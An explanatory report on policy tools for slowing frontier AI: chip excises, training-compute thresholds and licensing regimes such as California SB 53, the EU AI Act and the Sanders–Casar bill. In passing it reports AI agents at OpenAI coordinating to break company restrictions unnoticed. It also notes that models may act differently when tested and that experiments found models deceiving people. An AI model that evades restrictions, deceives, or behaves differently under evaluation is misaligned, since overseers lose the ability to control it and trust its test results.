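# Chip taxes, training compute thresholds and licensing as ways to slow frontier AI

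## How frontier AI is built and where government can intervene

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies build them with enormous amounts of computing power ("compute"), which comes from specialised chips that very few firms can make. People who want to slow frontier AI have therefore looked for ways to do so through compute. Governments could tax the chips, attach legal duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, or require a licence for the largest training runs. The debate centres on the United States, where Democrats' sweeping victories in the November 2026 elections made AI safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

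People disagree about whether AI development should slow down. Those in favour argue that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than anyone is learning to test, secure and control them. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants development slow enough to steer safely but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people but insists that the building of smarter AI continue (*People must remain in control of the future*). Some in Congress want to go further, including Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona,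 who has called for a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). President Trump rejects a slowdown. "We oppose any form of robust regulation," he told a summit in Shenzhen in November (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his position to rivalry with China and a belief, shared by his allies, that the warnings are overblown or self-serving.

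### Training, post-training and inference

A frontier model is an artificial neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights. In the first large stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next word in a stretch of text. The training program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of words.

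All of this comes down to multiplying and adding, so one can count the steps. A single operation on a number with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total that went into making a model is its training compute. (FLOP/s, which looks almost the same, is a speed. The two relate as miles do to miles per hour.) A common approximation for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

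where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 400 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B of 2024, therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers pay for so much compute because they can predict how much it will reduce a model's average error. If L is that error and C is the training compute, then over a wide range L ≈ (C₀/C)^α, where researchers estimate the constants C₀ and α from smaller runs. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion. Researchers call such relations scaling laws, and Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that more than a decade of evidence supports them. Scaling laws describe only average error, and skill at a particular task can appear abruptly, though researchers dispute how much of that abruptness comes from the way tests are scored (Sastry, Heim and colleagues,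 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

After pre-training, a model can continue text fluently but is a poor assistant. Developers fix this in post-training, where they fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the training program adjusts the weights to favour outputs that people approve of or that pass a check, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that post-training typically needs much less compute than pre-training. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, which is how they make models that reason at length before they answer.

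Inference means running the finished model. One answer takes very little compute, but a popular service produces billions of them, and in total inference takes more compute than training. Sastry and colleagues collected estimates that inference accounted for 60% of Google's energy use for machine learning and 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. Both figures predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of the general pattern than of current shares.

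*The Closing Window*, by Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run one copy. Barnett concludes that governments would find training much easier to restrain than inference. Developers also use compute to try out many ideas before the final training run that produces the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, found that final training runs made up only a small share of research compute spending at each of the three companies it examined: OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax.

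### Why the largest runs need tens of thousands of chips

These chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. An Nvidia H100, the standard accelerator of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in real training. At that speed, one chip would need about 2,800 years to perform the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example above. According to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. With that many chips, the same computation would take about 64 days.

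Developers can only partly make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. A run ten times the size of the example would need about 38,000 H100s to finish within nine months. Newer accelerators are several times faster, so fewer would be needed, but developers have used such gains to train bigger models. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Sastry and colleagues attribute the difference to rising investment in larger clusters.

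A cluster is a set of accelerators that work as one machine. During training, each chip handles part of the model or part of the data, and the chips must exchange results after every step, thousands of times a day. Slow links would leave them idle, so developers have generally put the whole cluster on one site with very fast cabling. Such a site therefore needs a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

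### An excise, a threshold and a licence

An excise is a tax on one kind of good, and governments usually collect it from the maker or importer. For example, fuel companies pay a set amount per gallon of motor fuel, and drivers pay the tax as part of the pump price. A chip tax would be an excise on accelerators, due when the maker first sells them or when someone imports them.

A threshold is an amount above which a legal duty begins. For example, a traveller may bring any sum of cash into the United States but must declare it if it exceeds $10,000. A compute threshold sets such an amount for the computation used to train an AI model. The legislature has to decide separately what the duty is. It may require the developer to report the training run, test the model, or get permission.

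A licence is government permission to do something that is otherwise prohibited. For example, nobody may drive on a public road without one, however well they drive. Unlike a reporting duty, a licensing requirement lets the government stop a training run. A developer under a reporting duty can carry on after telling the government about the run, but a developer who needs a licence has to wait for approval, which the government may refuse.

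### From the chip designer to the developer

Nvidia designs most accelerators. It had over 90% of the market for data-center GPUs, according to figures from 2021 and 2023 cited by Sastry and colleagues. Nvidia has no factory for these chips, so it sends its designs to a contract fab, which makes chips for other companies. For the most advanced chips, it nearly always uses Taiwan's TSMC. In 2020 TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced generations, and Samsung held the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. Only a few companies supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

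Finished accelerators go to a server assembler, such as Foxconn or Quanta, which mounts them in machines, commonly eight at a time, with ordinary processors and networking equipment. The taxable chips therefore often arrive at American ports inside complete servers. The servers then go to a data center, which is often owned by a different company from the one that will train models there. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google, by contrast, designs chips, owns data centers and develops models.

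| Stage | Typical company | What would apply there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design and first sale | Nvidia | Chip tax, on sales within the country |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Nothing directly; the tax falls due at sale or import |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta | Nothing directly, for the same reason |
| Port of entry | The importer | Chip tax |
| Data center | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Reporting duty for large clusters and for customers' large runs |
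| Training | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Reporting duty or licence for runs above the threshold |

Governments have already intervened at some of these points. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report on their largest training runs and owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. Some licensing proposals would also apply at the data center, by requiring a licence for access to a large amount of compute. Export licences govern where a chip may go and don't give permission to train a model. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require a US licence before advanced accelerators reach customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as Business Standard reported.

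### Why compute attracts regulators

Besides compute, a developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, make the fullest argument that governments should act on compute, and they credit T. Hwang with making an early version of it in 2018. They say compute has four properties that the other ingredients lack or have to a lesser degree.

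Large clusters are hard to hide. They fill buildings the size of several football fields, need construction permits and grid connections, and draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. Their waste heat also gives them a distinctive thermal signature, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. The treaty would also use purchase records to trace chips to their owners. Satellite images can reveal a data center but may not show whether it holds accelerators or ordinary servers, and they cannot show which program is running. A government needs the owner's cooperation or an inspector inside to learn that.

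Governments can also deny access to compute. A chip in use for one job is unavailable for another, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. Knowledge is harder to withhold, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Trained models are also easy to copy. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading openly published models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

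Compute can also be counted. Chips have known speeds, so an inspector who knows how many a cluster holds can multiply number by speed by time to get the most training compute it could have delivered in, say, a month. Nobody can measure a research team's talent this way. The count is less informative about the model that comes out. Sastry and colleagues call training compute a high-level proxy for what a model can do, and expect direct measurements of capability to allow better-targeted rules as the science improves.

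The last property is that chips come from few suppliers. A government has to deal with only a few designers, fabs and toolmakers, and new ones take many years and billions of dollars to establish. This helps most with chips that haven't left the factory. Barnett judges new production considerably easier to track than chips that buyers already have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the same weakness in US export controls, which assume that someone can verify who uses a chip after it is sold but provide no way to do so.

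The faster sales of new chips grow, the less it matters that a government has no record of older ones. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that rate held, a government that began recording every sale today would, after one year, have records for about 60% of all AI computing power ever sold. The other 40% would be in chips sold before recording began.

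## The case for taxing chips

Supporters of a chip tax want to raise the price of accelerators for all buyers and let them decide how to respond. Officials would not have to decide whether a model is safe. A developer who thinks a training run is worth the extra cost could go ahead without seeking permission. Others might train smaller models, run fewer experiments or look for methods that need less compute.

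The case for taxing chips comes from the economics of pollution. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to Arthur Pigou, who wrote about factory smoke in 1920. A factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the neighbours' dirty air, so the factory runs more than it would if the owner paid for that too. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A Pigouvian tax charges the owner for it, at a rate equal to the harm one more unit of the activity does to others.

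Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI. Developers keep the gains from a more powerful model, while everyone bears the risk that its makers lose control of it or that someone uses it to build a weapon. Suppose one more AI chip costs $30,000 and exposes other people to $7,500 of expected harm (the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability). A company that expects to earn $33,000 from the chip will buy it and make $3,000, though society loses $4,500. A $7,500 tax would stop that purchase. A company that expects to earn $45,000 would still buy the chip, and its purchase would do more good than harm even with the risk included. The tax collector doesn't need to know what either company plans to do with the chip.

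Charles Jones, a Stanford economist whom Gilson (2026) interviewed, describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each company sees little point in slowing down if the others carry on, even though all of them might prefer a slower race. A chip tax would raise costs for all of them at once, at least within the country that levies it.

Governments already know how to run taxes, and companies know how to pay them. Faivre and Cen contrast this with AI audits and safety standards, which still need new methods and scarce experts. They add that Congress can pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

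The tax rate is hard to set. The $7,500 above is an invented figure, and nobody knows the true one. Jones's own estimates of how much the United States should spend on reducing catastrophic risk from AI vary widely. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average was slightly more than 8% of GDP, but in about a third of them the answer was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending did no good. Even these figures don't measure how much risk one more chip adds. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that compute may benefit outsiders, in which case Pigou's reasoning would call for a subsidy.

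Raising the price of compute also doesn't automatically make developers more careful. Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author modelled companies that divide their spending between safety and performance. According to their summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, when the companies are identical, a higher price improves safety only if safety gets more expensive fast enough as performance rises. They call price changes alone unpromising and prefer charges that depend on conduct, such as a discount for companies that pass a safety audit. That might work better, but unlike a plain chip tax, it would require someone to do the auditing.

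### Slowing AI or raising money

"Compute tax" is a loose term for taxes on chips and on their use, and supporters of these taxes have different goals. *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that opposes the tax, says some supporters want to slow AI by making it more expensive and others want to fund a universal basic income. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, another think tank opposed to the tax, reports that prominent supporters hope to give workers and policymakers time to adjust.

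Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, favors an AI tax for its revenue and wants the proceeds to go directly to ordinary people, PYMNTS reported. Jones also suggests a tax on GPUs, to pay for safety research. *compute tax* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, defends a GPU tax as a last resort for a government that already collects nearly as much as it can from other taxes and still risks a debt spiral. The post concedes that the tax would do significant economic damage in the meantime.

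Economists have a strong objection to taxing chips as an ordinary way to raise revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) class accelerator chips as capital goods, which companies use to make other things. Taxing capital goods discourages production, so they would tax what people consume instead. A shorter version, *The future of tax policy*, compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek and Lockwood would reconsider if autonomous AI systems came to absorb much of the economy's output, because taxes on human consumption wouldn't reach that output.

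Korinek and Lockwood's paper considers only revenue and leaves aside existential risk and other external harms. It therefore makes a good case against relying on a chip tax to fund the government, but a much weaker one against using the tax to slow frontier AI. They object that the tax would discourage investment in AI infrastructure, but people who want to slow AI support it for that reason.

Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that the two aims conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax, and one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. This is true at the extremes but overstated in between. Take a company that will spend $100 million on AI chips regardless of price. With a 25% tax, it gets chips worth $80 million and pays $20 million in tax. With a 100% tax, it gets chips worth $50 million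 and pays $50 million in tax. The higher tax slows the company more and also raises more money. The aims conflict when higher prices make buyers cut their total spending, and the conflict becomes severe if they cut it a lot.

### Chips, computing time, tokens and training runs

The choice of what to tax matters at least as much as the rate. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish a tax on a stock, such as the computing hardware a company owns, from a tax on a flow, such as the output the hardware produces. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists many more options, from data center water fees to a tax on robotaxis. Two of the 34 are chip taxes, one on computer equipment and the other a tariff or export fee on AI chips. None is a tax on training runs. A tax on training alone would poorly serve most of Ramzanali's aims, which include revenue, fairness and checks on corporate power.

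| Tax | When it falls due | Main weakness as a brake on frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | At first sale or import, or each year of ownership | Charges harmless and dangerous uses alike |
| Computing time | For each chip-hour or FLOP | Needs records from inside data centers |
| Tokens | When a customer pays for a model's output | Misses most of the work of building the model |
| Training runs | When a developer trains a model | Needs a measured total for every taxable run |

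An excise on chips is a one-off charge, so it makes a new cluster more expensive to build but no more expensive to run. It also doesn't apply to chips sold before it began. An annual tax on ownership would cover those chips, but the government would need a register of who owns them.

A tax on computing time applies to old and new chips and gives their owner a reason to use them less. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions one version, a charge on the number of FLOP each company uses. Another is a sales tax on the computing time that data centers rent out. Faivre and Cen warn that large companies could avoid the sales tax by building their own data centers, unless the government also taxed their internal use. Internal use has no sale price, so the tax on it would have to be a fixed amount per unit.

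AI companies often bill customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on that bill. At a 10% rate, a provider that bills a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. They would exempt businesses that buy AI to produce something else. They rate a tax on FLOP as equally easy to audit, but they rate its risk to innovation as high and that of a token tax as low. The low risk makes a token tax attractive for raising money from AI but a poor way to slow the frontier, since a developer can spend months on pre-training, experiments and reinforcement learning without selling a token.

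Badly designed taxes on use could push developers towards larger models. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, considers a fixed tax on each request that a program sends to a model. Developers would avoid designs that make many calls to a small model and would train the most powerful model they could, so that each answer was worth the tax. He would tax training runs instead, because he thinks scaling them up poses the greatest danger.

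### What a 25% tax would add to a large training run

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the H100's rate in real training, takes 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 690 million chip-hours. If a chip works continuously for four years before its owner replaces it, the run uses up the working lives of about 20,000 chips. At $30,000 each, those chips cost about $600 million. A 25% tax, or $7,500 a chip, adds about $150 million to the cost of the run.

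To finish within nine months, the developer would need about 106,000 chips at once, far more than 20,000. They would cost $3.2 billion, plus about $790 million in tax. Most of that expense should be counted toward the work the chips do afterwards. The example leaves out electricity, buildings and networking, and newer chips would do the same work for less.

For the largest companies, $150 million is a small sum. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, they spend $150 million in less than two hours. But it would be a large sum for a regulator. Faivre and Cen report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, received up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The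 tax on one such run would be fifteen times that amount.

But the tax would also apply to chips used for experiments and for serving customers, so the total bill would be much larger than the tax on final training runs. Suppose the four companies spend half of the $725 billion on accelerators that the tax covers, and stick to that budget after the tax. They would then pay about $72 billion in tax and receive 20% fewer chips. This is the strongest reply to anyone who dismisses a 25% tax because they consider $150 million trivial.

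Even so, the delay would be short. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, sales would make up a 20% loss in about three months. A 100% tax, which would halve purchases under the same assumption, would set sales back by about nine months. To keep slowing the growth of compute, the government would have to keep raising the rate, and better algorithms and cheaper chips would counteract the tax.

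All of these figures also depend on buyers bearing the whole tax. Nvidia has little competition and could accept a lower profit on each chip to protect its sales. If it absorbed half of the tax, buyers would pay only 12.5% more. Korinek and Lockwood regard taxing such monopoly profits as an efficient way to raise money, because it doesn't discourage production. But the tax would slow AI development less if Nvidia absorbed more of it.

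### Harm that isn't proportional to chips

Pigou's reasoning fits carbon dioxide well. A ton does the same damage whoever emits it, and a thousand similar cars do about a thousand times as much damage as one. A tax per ton therefore charges emitters in proportion to the harm they do.

The harm from an AI chip depends on who uses it and for what. The first company to train a model that can, for example, design a dangerous virus creates a new risk and shows its rivals that it can be done. The tenth company to reach the same ability adds much less risk. A flat tax of $7,500 a chip would not reflect this difference. A leading developer that buys 100,000 chips to attempt something unprecedented would owe $750 million, the same as the combined bill for ten smaller companies that buy 10,000 chips each to reproduce last year's models, or for a group of laboratories that uses 100,000 chips for weather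 forecasting. Calero (2026) similarly argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a FLOP a frontier developer spends on research doesn't do the same harm as a FLOP at a startup.

This objection is serious for a tax meant to equal the harm. Such a tax would need a far higher rate for the leading developer than for the weather forecasters, so any single rate would undertax the leader or overtax everyone else. The objection matters less to someone who only wants to slow the growth of AI as a whole, or to raise revenue.

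### A rate that rises with the training run

Mowshowitz's answer is to tax training runs more than in proportion to their size, so that the largest pay the most per FLOP. He would take account of the size of the model and the amount of data as well as the compute. With compute alone, a simple version is

tax = $150 million × (C / 10²⁷)²,

where C is the run's training compute in FLOP. This formula matches the 25% chip tax at 10²⁷ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the tax by a hundred, whereas the bill under an ordinary chip tax grows only tenfold.

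| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of chips used | 25% chip tax | Progressive tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ | $6 million | $1.5 million | $15,000 |
| 10²⁶ | $60 million | $15 million | $1.5 million |
| 10²⁷ | $600 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| 10²⁸ | $6 billion | $1.5 billion | $15 billion |

A university that trained a modest model would pay little under such a tax, while a developer planning a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would pay two and a half times the cost of the chips. The tax is still an imperfect measure of harm, because the tenth company to train a model of a given size would owe as much as the first unless the government lowered the rates as the frontier advanced.

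The drawback of this improvement is that the government can no longer collect the tax when someone buys a chip. Under a flat tax, the total for two runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is the same as for one run of 10²⁷, so the collector only has to count chips. Under the progressive formula, the total is $75 million for the two smaller runs and $150 million for the single large one. The collector therefore needs information that a chip's seller doesn't have, namely which computations belonged to which model, on every cluster that contributed, and whether the developer started from a model it had already trained.

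A compute threshold requires the same information as the tax, but in less detail. An inspector applying a threshold only needs to know whether a run exceeded it, while a progressive tax depends on the exact total. Under the formula above, a developer who understated its compute by 20% would cut its bill by 36%. The government could exempt small runs to reduce paperwork, but the exemption would itself be a compute threshold.

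Mowshowitz accepts that a tax on training runs needs detection and monitoring. He argues that this is much easier than monitoring every use of AI, because large runs are easier to find and an inspector who comes across a model in use can ask whether its developer paid the tax. This is a fair argument for taxing training rather than use, but an excise on chips would still be simpler than either.

Calero would apply a progressive tax to all the compute a company spends on research and development, up to a hard cap. This would cover far more compute than a tax on final training runs alone, which Calero estimates account for only about 10% of the total. It would also remove the incentive to divide one run into several within the same company. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from serving customers, which can run on the same chips.

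A government might try to keep collecting the tax at the point of sale by charging higher rates to companies that buy more chips. But cloud companies own nearly all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The buyer would be the cloud company, which might use the chips to train a frontier model or to serve thousands of small customers.

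## The case for compute thresholds and licences

A chip tax does the least to slow a developer that can easily afford it and wants to go ahead. Supporters of compute thresholds and licences have that developer in mind. They believe that most of the danger from AI comes from a few very large training runs, that a government can identify those runs before they start, and that some of them shouldn't happen, however much tax the developer would pay.

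By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than a million. More compute reduces a model's average error, so supporters expect new and dangerous abilities to appear first in the largest models. A rule that begins at 10²⁵ FLOP could cover those models and exempt almost everyone else.

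Developers also know roughly how big a training run will be before it begins, because they have to choose the number of weights, gather the data and reserve thousands of chips. A law can therefore require them to report the run in advance, before there is a model to test for dangerous abilities.

Suppose a developer expects a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP to earn it $5 billion, and the run exposes everyone else to $20 billion of expected harm. A 25% chip tax would add about $150 million to the cost, and the developer would pay it and go ahead. A tax equal to the harm would stop the run, but if officials put the harm at only $4 billion, the developer would still pay and go ahead. Under a licensing system, officials need only judge that the run is too dangerous to permit. The economist Martin Weitzman made the general argument in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that when harm rises steeply beyond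 some point and the regulator is unsure of companies' costs, mistakes in setting a quantity limit tend to do less damage than mistakes in setting a tax. Supporters of licensing think frontier AI has such a point, though nobody knows where it is.

Lawsuits can't fully compensate for the largest disasters. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so a disaster that killed ten million people would do about $130 trillion of harm. No company could pay that in damages, and because a company can lose only what it owns, it has too little reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

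Supporters also doubt that developers will stop themselves. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each voluntarily promised to halt or delay work if the dangers exceeded their safeguards. The release also cites an incident revealed in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. By the sponsors' account, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The agents were working inside the company, so a rule that applied only to the sale of finished models wouldn't have prevented the incident. This is a good argument for requiring permission before training as well as before release.

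### Notice, safety duties, licences and bans

A compute threshold determines which models a rule covers, and the rule can be mild or severe. The mildest rules only require developers to notify the government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers of models above the threshold had to tell the government how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found.

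Safety duties go further and require the developer to act on the risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Unless it successfully argues that its model is an exception, it must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights against theft and report serious incidents. It doesn't need approval to train or sell the model, but the Commission can later order the model off the market.

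California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.17% of the cost of the chips for a 10²⁷ FLOP run. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law.

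A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, falls between a safety duty and a licence. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a Department of Energy testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers would have to take part and give officials the information they requested, but their models wouldn't have to pass the tests.

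A licence is stricter, and a ban is stricter still, because the developer can't apply for permission. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence in the United Kingdom, drawn up by the campaign group ControlAI. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Strength | Status in November 2026 |
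| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Notice | Revoked in 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶, plus revenue for the main duties | Safety duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶, plus revenue | Safety duties | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice and safety duties | In force |
| Hawley bill (S. 2938) | 10²⁶ | Compulsory testing before release | Introduced |
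| Sanders–Casar bill (H.R. 10538, S. 5493) | 10²⁵ | Pause, then licence; separate ban on superintelligence | Introduced |

Federal policy is weaker than any of these proposals. In September 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump agreeing to audits and outside evaluations, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released.

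### An approval scheme from application to revocation

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out how a licence for frontier AI might work, using a model Salvador calls "approval regulation". Under this model, a company may not sell a product, and sometimes may not develop it, until a regulator has seen experimental evidence that it is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates new drugs this way, as the Federal Aviation Administration does new aircraft. Salvador would apply it only to the largest AI projects and would require approval twice, before large-scale training and again before deployment.

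A developer planning a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, for example, would have to submit an application giving the run's planned size, the type of data, the security around the weights and the results of tests on its previous models. Officials could approve the run, refuse it or attach conditions, such as stopping to test partly trained versions. Once training ended, the regulator could test the model itself to see, for instance, whether it helped an amateur make a pathogen and whether its safeguards held up against people trying to break them. The developer could deploy the model only after a second approval, and monitoring would continue while the model was in use. If a new danger emerged, the regulator could withdraw its approval and require the developer to shut the service down.

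Salvador identifies five difficulties: preventing deployment without approval, deciding what counts as ready, running reliable experiments, letting safe models leave the process early and keeping the burden on companies low. The experiments look hardest. A drug trial compares recovery rates between patients who took the drug and patients who didn't. AI testers have no agreed measure comparable to recovery, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

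Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a regulator can withdraw a mistaken approval. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017 after relying heavily on Boeing's own engineers. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded it in March 2019 for 20 months. The FAA could do this because it knew where every plane was. A regulator could withdraw an AI model in the same way if the model ran only in its developer's data centers. If the developer had published the weights, anyone might have a copy and withdrawing approval would achieve little, so effective regulation would depend almost entirely on getting the first decision right.

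### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It combines a pause, a licence and a ban, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would administer all three.

The pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, a threshold that the department's secretary would adjust every year. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, and developers couldn't deploy systems they hadn't already released. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, took more than three times the threshold to train in 2024. Taken at face value, the pause is so broad that it would stop a university from fine-tuning that model and might stop a developer from retraining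 a released model to fix a dangerous flaw.

The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The department could therefore prolong the pause by hiring slowly, which would give the industry a strong reason to want the department running quickly.

Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The company would submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). These two points of control resemble Salvador's. The secretary would also get complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission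 to Train AI Models*, 2026). Officials could then check for themselves whether a run matched its application.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent and wouldn't depend on training compute. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the sponsors' definition, which covers AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains" and AI able to destroy or disempower humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered AI that matched people across a broad range of tasks. Models already on sale might have met the earlier definition.

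Another clause may bring the same problem back. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. The self-modification criterion is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human input. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deceptive behaviour, reported in 2024 that several leading models had deceived people in its experiments. Unless the department interpreted the deception criterion narrowly, it might have to ban many of the AI systems people already use.

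People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The sponsors' first announcement added a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Prison terms would make it much harder to recruit engineers for an illegal training run, even for a company that would treat a $1 million fine as a business expense.

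Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Both versions went to committee and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

### A Senate draft that would let officials block a release

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a milder bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms, which Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they must aim to prevent catastrophes when designing their products. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The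 bill would also override state AI laws. The senators hadn't published a text by mid-September 2026 and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

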